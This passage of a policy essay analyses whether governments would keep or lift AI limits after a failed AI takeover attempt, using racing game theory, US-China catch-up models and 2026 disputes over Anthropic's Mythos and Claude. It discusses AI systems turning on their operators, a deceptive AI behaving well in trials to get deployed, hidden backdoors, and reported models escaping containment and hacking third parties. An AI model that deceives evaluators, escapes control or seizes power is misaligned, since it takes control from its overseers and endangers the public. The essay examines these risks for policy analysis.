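Sabotage is another possibility, because a state can attack a rival's project without running dangerous systems of its own. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states threaten to disable any project heading for superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think the idea deserves study but doubt it could last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state make dangerous progress without the huge data centers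 that saboteurs can find. And if developers learned to resist cyberattacks, the threat would depend on missiles, which could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

### How carefully states race

A government that restarts can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a race between teams. Each team has some level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster.

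The teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value a rival's success at 1 minus their "enmity," so at an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with capability varying over the same range as safety, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster at full enmity and 42 percent at half that enmity.

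In this model, enmity depends on how bad a government thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A failed takeover attempt could therefore lower enmity by making governments fear disaster more, even if they like each other no better. If a government used to see a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and now sees it as halfway between a disaster and its own success, its enmity has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If both governments changed their minds in this way, they would still race, and the risk would fall by more than a third but remain enormous.

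Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams were safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised part of this result by letting luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In highly decisive races, knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger, because competitors who learn they are close cut safety drastically. In less decisive races, this knowledge reduces the danger, because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

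A takeover attempt would demonstrate what the system's developer can build. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as having a similar effect. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite program only after the launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. A close follower might also speed up if it learned that its rival's AI had nearly seized power.

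If a government classified the evidence from a takeover attempt, that could backfire too, because a rival might think the government had a much larger lead than it did. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4.

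A distant follower may be less of a problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This is reassuring for a short pause but less so for a long one, which may give the follower time to catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, which added to their own risk of disaster. When that risk could exceed about 13 percent, two players who always chose safe development did better over the whole game than two who always chose unsafe development, but the unsafe choice still had the higher payoff in each round. Governments that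 review their AI limits one budget at a time could face a similar temptation, although a laboratory game is very different from government decision-making.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Some writers argue that racing was never in a state's interest, even before any incident. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the reason people give for racing to superintelligence, that it would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that a system able to defeat a nuclear power would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and that rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished. Even if neither happened, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on this work and warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more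 likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is even 12 percent likely to do so. In the assurance game built from Gan's formulas, the rival had to be 83 percent likely to hold back. Even in an assurance game, then, how confident a state must be in its rival depends on how much worse a race is than a pause, which still has to be estimated.

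Katzke and Futerman give the best counterexample to their own argument. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad and cares only about its survival, it would build. A failed takeover attempt could reverse this decision by raising the estimated risk of losing control above 20 percent. But the attempt might also persuade officials that superintelligence is close, and that China is therefore more likely to reach it. If both estimates rise, the government may still choose to build.

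The argument also covers only some of the limits a government would probably adopt. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. Their argument supports a cap on the largest training runs much better than it supports a ban on AI agents that hack foreign networks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their conclusion by changing the payoffs one at a time. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of several catastrophic risks, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one risk still has to worry about the others.

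That change by itself leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, since a state still gets more by racing alone than by joining in restraint. So they also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A lead may not bring domination if rivals can steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and nobody dominates if the AI escapes control.

Racing and pausing are now equally good if the rival pauses, but racing is still better if the rival races, by 1 to 0. With these payoffs, even a slight chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. Their payoffs also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, which would favor pausing. But they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is sure to race regardless.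 Their argument is therefore a good reason to adopt reciprocal limits, but a weaker reason to keep limits after a rival has clearly abandoned its own.

### How officials might read the attempt

These games require a plausible change in beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, someone who gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance should move to 35 percent after seeing evidence that is a little over twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Moving from 10 percent to 35 percent takes evidence that is nearly five times as likely. In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so many governments might reasonably start near 10 percent.

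A genuine bid for power could be evidence of that strength. But officials would also see that people had stopped it, which is some evidence that people can stop such attempts. If a successful defense is twice as likely when AI is manageable as when it is dangerous, the attempt itself must be more than four times as likely when AI is dangerous to raise a government's estimate of that danger from 20 to 35 percent. An easy victory might leave the government more confident than before that AI is manageable.

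Much also depends on how officials explain the attempt. If they blame one company's mistake, they may punish that company without raising their estimate of the risk from other developers. If engineers find and fix the flaw, officials may consider the problem solved. They will raise their estimate for every advanced program, including a careful one run by their own armed forces, only if they take the attempt as evidence about the technology itself.

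Blaming a foreign rival does even less for restraint. Suppose the attempt happens in China, and American officials blame Chinese carelessness. They raise the risk from a Chinese program to 35 percent and from a race to 50 percent, but keep the risk from an American program at 20 percent. A breakout is still worth 3.2 to them, and a race at 0.7 still beats waiting at 0.45. The game therefore remains a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the same two increases produced an assurance game when officials applied them to their own program as well.

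In *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, Futerman (2025) argues that a warning shot helps only if the public comes to see ever more advanced AI as the danger. If people blame terrorists, China or "poor implementation" instead, supporters of acceleration can argue that the answer to bad AI is more good AI. He expects the fight over what an incident means to take place within days or weeks, and its outcome to depend heavily on which stories were already circulating. He also notes that responses to nuclear accidents have often been far out of proportion to the risk. A frightening but minor attempt could therefore lead to stricter limits than a serious one that the public never understood.

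Less serious incidents in 2026 have already led people to opposite conclusions. Before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese governments that September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cited AI models that had escaped containment and hacked third parties as a sign that control was falling behind. It urged the two countries to work together to create more time. President Trump rejected a slowdown the same month.

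Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried about losing control. They cite the AI safety summits, the new government safety institutes and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the White House declared a race for dominance. It is good evidence of public concern and some official interest, but weak evidence of what a defense ministry would give up.

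Defense officials may be the hardest to convince. Futerman recalls that the American national security establishment consistently considered nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests, implausible. If the theory was right, a large nuclear attack could have devastated the attacker even without retaliation. Officials whose plans depended on the restricted AI systems would have a similar reason to treat a takeover attempt as a fault that engineers could fix, and a cabinet would probably ask them whether the armed forces needed an exemption.

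## Which restricted capabilities a state would want back first

Defense officials would initially ask for only some of the restricted systems back. The first premise, that limiting AI means giving up capabilities with high security value, holds much better for some systems than for others.

### The parts of security value

How much a state loses by giving up a capability depends first on how much more it can do with that capability than with the substitutes the limits still allow. If last year's model can summarize nine-tenths of the intercepted messages that the banned model can, the state loses only the remaining tenth. The loss also depends on whether rivals have the capability. A state that gives up something only it has loses a lead, but if its rivals have it too, the state may lose its protection, which will probably frighten officials more. Speed matters as well, because a system that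 becomes useful within a week will look indispensable in a crisis, while one that needs three years of testing won't help any minister now in office.

AI that finds flaws in software does well on most of these counts. According to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026), partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving Mythos to selected organizations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The model was useful almost at once. Anthropic announced the project on April 7, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was already using Mythos. Weaker models can replace Mythos only for the easier work.

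Intelligence analysis is less valuable but just as quick to restart. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California notes that American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. According to CPO Magazine, the Pentagon's chief technology officer has described using it to summarize reports for analysts and to plan logistics. Older models and human analysts can do much of this work, so a cap on new training runs would hardly affect it.

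Autonomous weapons are harder to rank. Many need only small models, which a cap on the largest training runs would not restrict, and in peacetime a remote pilot is a good substitute. In war, jamming can cut the pilot's link to the weapon, which makes autonomy much more valuable. New weapons also take longer to build and test than software does.

AI that does AI research could bring the largest advantage. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's figures that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI models write 80 percent of the company's code. More code does not mean proportionately more discoveries. Still, Anthropic warns that the incentive to cheat during a pause would be enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

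The table gives a rough judgment of each capability.

| Capability | Size of advantage | Do rivals have it? | Substitutes under the limits | Time until useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defense | Large while much software is unpatched | In part | Older models, for simple flaws | Days |
| Cyber attack | Large, but targets can patch | In part | Human hackers, more slowly | Weeks |
| Intelligence analysis | Moderate | Yes | Older models and human analysts | Days |
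| Autonomous weapons | Moderate in peace, large in war | In part | Remotely piloted weapons | Months to years |
| Automated AI research | Possibly the largest | Yes | Human researchers, more slowly | Months |
| General commercial use | Small and indirect | Yes | Older models | Days |

### A likely order of reopening

A state would probably want cyber defense back first, along with any intelligence analysis that the limits had stopped. Both are useful within days, and a minister can defend them in public. After a cyberattack on a hospital, few politicians would want to explain why the government had kept its model switched off when the model could have found the flaw.

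A state would want cyber attack capabilities back soon after, because an agency already permitted to run the model on its own systems would only have to decide to use it against someone else's.

A state would probably want AI research back third, and would probably resume it quietly, because officials would find it hard to defend in public after a takeover attempt. But a government that suspected its rival of continuing the research would fear falling behind in it more than in any other capability. New autonomous weapons would come later, because substitutes exist and testing takes time. Commercial use would come last if security were the only consideration, although companies would press for it from the start.

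In a war, a state would want autonomous weapons back first. Evidence of a secret research program abroad would give the same priority to AI research. The order would also depend on how the takeover attempt happened. If the system had escaped by hacking, a cabinet would be least willing to restore its hacking tools, and if it had been running inside the armed forces, the generals would have trouble getting anything back. Substitutes could also remove the pressure to restore a capability. For example, a state whose permitted models were good enough at finding software flaws would have little reason to bring back the dangerous ones.

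### How exemptions work

Legislators can write an exemption into a law from the beginning. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." A system that is also sold to civilians remains under the Act for civilian uses. If the EU responded to a takeover attempt by adding new restrictions on AI systems to this Act, the exclusion would apply to them too unless legislators changed it, so European armies would not need to seek an exemption later.

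Other exemptions need only an official's signature, as with exemptions from the American pause on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The main American text on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need." Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole. A takeover attempt followed by a rival's buildup would easily qualify as such a need.

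The review's early history is more encouraging. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for those that did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* suggests a third, that no part of the department had tried because the review demanded so much, including three very senior signatures and evidence on 11 additional points. If that is right, a burdensome procedure can restrain an army for years without a single request being refused, at least while no major war is under way.

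In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made such procedures easier to avoid. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks," according to Air University.

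Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board appears to have the power to waive it, though it may or may not use that power on a weapons review. The board cannot waive the duty to tell Congress about waivers, because the US Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* made that duty law. Limits adopted after a takeover attempt would be safer in a statute for the same reason.

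An agency can also keep a limit but relabel the work it restricts. Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review some human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, and it does not cover cyber capabilities. The EU's Act leaves out AI that developers build solely for scientific research. These exceptions are sensible, but an agency could describe an AI agent that breaks into networks as a test of its own defenses, or a large training run as research into what went wrong, and inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise.

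Secrecy makes this harder to notice. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 organizations but named only 12, and the NSA was not among those named. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and the government has kept that framework confidential. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups objected to a secret process that gives the government priority access to such models. If limits on AI had classified exceptions, neither voters nor a rival state could tell whether the government was keeping to them.

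### Mythos and the order against foreign users

Three American cases from 2026 show how a government behaves when it wants a restricted capability. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. The NSA got access even though it is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

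In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Anonymous sources thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, but it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). The reported rationale was that America's adversaries would surely use such tools too (Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). If the reports are accurate, Mythos was supporting offensive work within about two months of Anthropic announcing it for defensive work.

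On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and the publicly released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

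The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Of the three cases, this comes closest to a state reopening a limit, because a government imposed a binding restriction after a security scare and dropped it within three weeks. But the scare was about misuse, and the order was meant to deny the models to foreigners, not to restrain American agencies. Lutnick also did not give a rival's progress as the reason for lifting it. The episode is some evidence against the sequence of reopening described above, since ordinary customers regained access in 18 days. According to Anthropic,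 the order had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a shutdown on that scale creates commercial pressure unrelated to an arms race.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over who could set limits on military AI. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) observes that contracts increasingly set these rules instead of laws or regulations. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon began to demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

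According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on February 24 but told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a category that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation on February 27.

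President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products that same day. The Treasury removed them within a week, but the Pentagon and similar agencies had up to six months. So even a ban that the government justified on national security grounds gave the armed forces the longest exemption. Anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine say the military kept using Claude during the attacks on Iran, after Hegseth had announced the ban.

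Substitutes may help explain why the Pentagon could risk the dispute. Claude had been the only AI model cleared for classified systems, but by May seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed agreements to provide models for those systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Mythos was much harder to replace, and the NSA used it despite the ban. This fits the idea that states are most reluctant to give up capabilities that have no substitutes, although politics also played a part in the dispute.

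The courts have disagreed about the designation. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done.

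In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, but as of late November the second designation stood. Courts may offer limited help in defending limits on AI in wartime. In April the same appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

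These cases are good evidence that the American government wants the most capable AI for its own agencies and will sometimes try to deny it to others. They support the first premise most strongly for cyber operations. But none of them involved the government giving up one of its own capabilities after an incident and then taking it back. Anthropic had set the limits on Mythos and Claude, and a defense ministry may resent a supplier's conditions far more than a legislature's.

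The Pentagon's own argument is consistent with that difference. It demanded all *lawful* uses, and in the official memorandum behind the designation it objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law." A statute passed after a takeover attempt would be part of the law, so officials who refused to take orders from a company might well obey Congress, though they would probably also lobby it for an exemption.

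### Systems that may turn on their operators

The order of reopening above assumes that a restricted system would do what its operators wanted. After a takeover attempt, that assumption would be in doubt, and a system that might turn against its operators could have negative security value. Suppose a system brings a gain G if it works as intended and a loss L if it turns against its operators, which happens with probability p. Its expected value is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative once p exceeds G ÷ (G + L). If the loss would be 20 times the gain, a 5 percent chance of it makes the system a liability.

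How much a state could lose by restoring a capability depends on what the system can reach. A model that summarizes intercepted messages on an isolated computer can mislead analysts, but it has few ways to seize power. An agent that breaks into foreign networks has many more, and a system that does AI research might pass its aims on to the models it builds. If officials took this argument seriously, they would restore intelligence analysis first and cyber attack and AI research last.

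In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon warned in a memorandum of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden backdoors. But the government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers rather than do without AI. After a takeover attempt, it could easily do the same, blaming one company's model and buying another's. That would protect it only if the flaw were unique to the first company.

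Armed forces have also used unreliable systems when they felt they had to. In 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it, and the navy kept using torpedoes of that type. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American warplane, killing three airmen, and the army kept the system in service. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but still insisted on the right to use Claude that way. This is weaker evidence, because he may have had no immediate plan to do it.

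Torpedoes and missile batteries are imperfect comparisons. Their failures killed a limited number of people, and a deceptive AI system, unlike a faulty torpedo, might behave well in trials in order to be deployed. Nuclear weapons are a closer match for the scale of the danger. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In 1961 one of these planes broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one from exploding. The flights continued for another seven years, through further crashes in Spain and Greenland. When the air force ended the flights in 1968, the United States had about a thousand long-range missiles on land and more in submarines, so it had less need for airborne bombers.

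## How long a leading state can stop alone

A state that kept every restricted system switched off would not fall behind at once. The third premise, that a rival would close the gap while the limits last, therefore depends on how fast the rival could advance with nobody ahead to learn from. Most public estimates of China's position do not measure that speed.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Gan separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. The capability gap is the difference between what two countries' best models can do now. The lag is the time since the leader's models were as good as the follower's are today. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped, and it limits how long a state can safely stop alone.

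When progress accelerates, a follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. In Gan's scenario, capability runs from 0, when AI can do the work of the engineers who build it, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, but the second half takes only about 3 months. By the paper's formulas, a follower exactly six months behind trails by about 0.10 in month 6 and by about 0.71 in month 18.

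News reports often give the gap in performance rather than the lag in time. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. That figure doesn't show how many months China would need to close it, with or without American models to learn from.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lag

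In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Learning closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts with a gap of G₀, the catch-up time follows in three steps:

1. The gap G shrinks by a + δG per month.
2. After t months, the gap is therefore (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
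3. This reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a, so the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the rate at which the follower was learning from the leader when the leader halted, divided by the rate at which it was making its own discoveries. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u) ÷ u, which is always more than 1. The more a follower depends on the leader, the longer it takes to catch up relative to its lag.

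Suppose a follower six months behind would need 12 months, twice its lag, to catch a halted leader. This requires u to be about 3.9. If the initial gap is 100 points, the follower at first gains about 13.3 points a month by learning and 3.4 by its own research. At that pace it would close the gap in six months, but its learning slows as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. It makes up 69 points in the first six months and takes another six to make up the last 31.

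The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it to infer how much the follower depends on the leader. If the lag is six months and catching up takes 12, about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from the leader. With a four-month lag, the share would have to be 94 percent. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much computing power as the leader.

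The length of a safe pause depends heavily on where Chinese progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish capabilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Smuggled chips would keep working during a pause, though, so in Gan's terms they belong with the follower's own research.

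### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances by ν points a month, the gap moves toward (ν − a) ÷ δ. The follower never overtakes if ν is at least a, because the gap then moves toward a value of zero or more. If ν is below that threshold, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first. In the example above, the threshold is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's former speed.

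A leader that stays above the threshold still loses some of its safety margin. At half its former speed, its lead settles at about 37 points, and the time it could safely halt falls from 12 months to just under 7. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research and negotiating with China. If that fails and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Taken literally, that means staying just above the threshold, where the lead shrinks almost to nothing and a burst of Chinese progress could erase it.

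When Gan lets progress accelerate, a leader that normally puts half its computing power into making models more capable can stay ahead by putting in only about 0.86 percent. If it puts in 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the follower's own research is weak, equal to what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce.

That probably underestimates China. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, and Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one. China would therefore have 11 to 14 percent of the American total. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so China would do its own research at about 33 to 38 percent of the American pace, not 13 percent. The paper's variants with stronger followers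 suggest that a follower six months behind would catch up in around eight months. National totals are an imperfect guide, since neither country pools its computing power in one project, but a year looks more like an optimistic estimate than a central one.

### How far behind is China?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the most recent estimates. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, and the best of these is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When Moonshot published it on November 4, 2026, the model matched a benchmark score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day between releases. An estimate of the lag therefore depends partly on when someone makes it.

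On the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Wang estimates the gap at six to nine months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, but this is not strictly a comparison between China and the United States, since American companies also publish open models.

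People have said before that China was reaching the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Moonshot claimed in July that its earlier model, Kimi K3, performed about as well as the best American ones. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

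If catch-up time is about a third longer than the lag, as in the case of the stronger follower above, a lag of three to nine months would let the United States stop alone for roughly four to 12 months. The third premise would then be false for a ban of one season but true for one of several years. Lifland thinks that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and that the American lead is nowhere near that long.

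### What released models leave out

The lag between released models can be a poor measure of the gap that worries a defense ministry. Raschka notes that companies may have better models they have not released. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public while the NSA was using it, so for a time the best American hacking tool did not appear in comparisons of public models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies, the real lag is longer than the published one. A Chinese laboratory could also keep its best model for the army, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

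General benchmarks also combine skills that differ greatly in their importance to security, so a follower could match the leader at writing essays but be well behind at breaking into networks. Followers with little computing power have to choose where to use it. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI with a fraction of the computing power, "at least on some benchmarks."

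If two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips gets more power from them because it can run more copies. Parrack argues that as AI improves, computing power increasingly substitutes for people. It lets a country employ more AI researchers, run more experiments at once and put more AI workers into the economy or, if necessary, the military. If the United States paused at the frontier, it would still have these advantages with the models its limits allowed.

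These considerations mostly suggest that published lags understate the American advantage. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, goes further and argues that people who claim pacing would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. But the advantage in chips would protect a pausing country only if it kept the chips and could use them quickly. Parrack considers whether China might pool its computing power while the United States cannot, and whether export controls might fail during the slowdown.

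### When caution at home raises the danger

A state that limits its own AI while a rival races can face a higher risk of catastrophe as well as a loss of power. Gan models several domestic rules for a leader whose follower never slows down. Under one rule, the leader slows just enough to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and moves the freed computing power into safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when the model counts only the leader's program, but the global chance, which includes the follower's program, rises from 80 to 97 percent.

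The ceiling backfires because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable and dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. The world then spends longer with two very dangerous programs, and the follower has done less safety research. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

Other rules do much better:

| Rule in the leading state, with the follower racing | Global chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | If the follower carries on to the end |
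|---|---|---|
| No limits | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for making models more capable, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research uses only models of a certain age | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The middle column rests on the strong assumption that once either country's AI reaches the top of the capability scale, the other country's program stops being dangerous, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to intervene. Delay near the finish is therefore very harmful, which counts against the ceiling. In the last column, the follower's program stays dangerous until it finishes too. The ceiling then does no worse than having no limits, but only because catastrophe is nearly certain in both cases.

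Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The 94 percent figure for a pause would fall to 62 percent if the follower learned equally fast, or to 47 percent if it instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress. Sharing safety research could therefore help a paused leader a great deal. The high starting risk comes from another judgment by the AI Futures Project. In a slower takeoff, where the leader needs 36 months instead of 18 to reach the top of the scale, even the best-timed pause leaves a 49 percent risk.

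The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The finding about timing is more useful, because a government shaken by a takeover attempt would want rules that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. This resembles the age rule in the table, which raises the global risk to 87 percent when the follower races. Lifland projects that such a waiting period would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. That might use up most of a short lead, but a state with a year's lead could wait that long and stay ahead.

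### Buying time with chip controls and better security

A leading state that does not trust its rival can try to slow the rival down. In Gan's baseline, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or its learning from the leader adds about 0.6 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends the catch-up time to 13.5 months, halving the growth of its research capacity extends it to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader extends it to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time from this slower learning to pause for longer, the global risk also falls from 29 to 18 percent.

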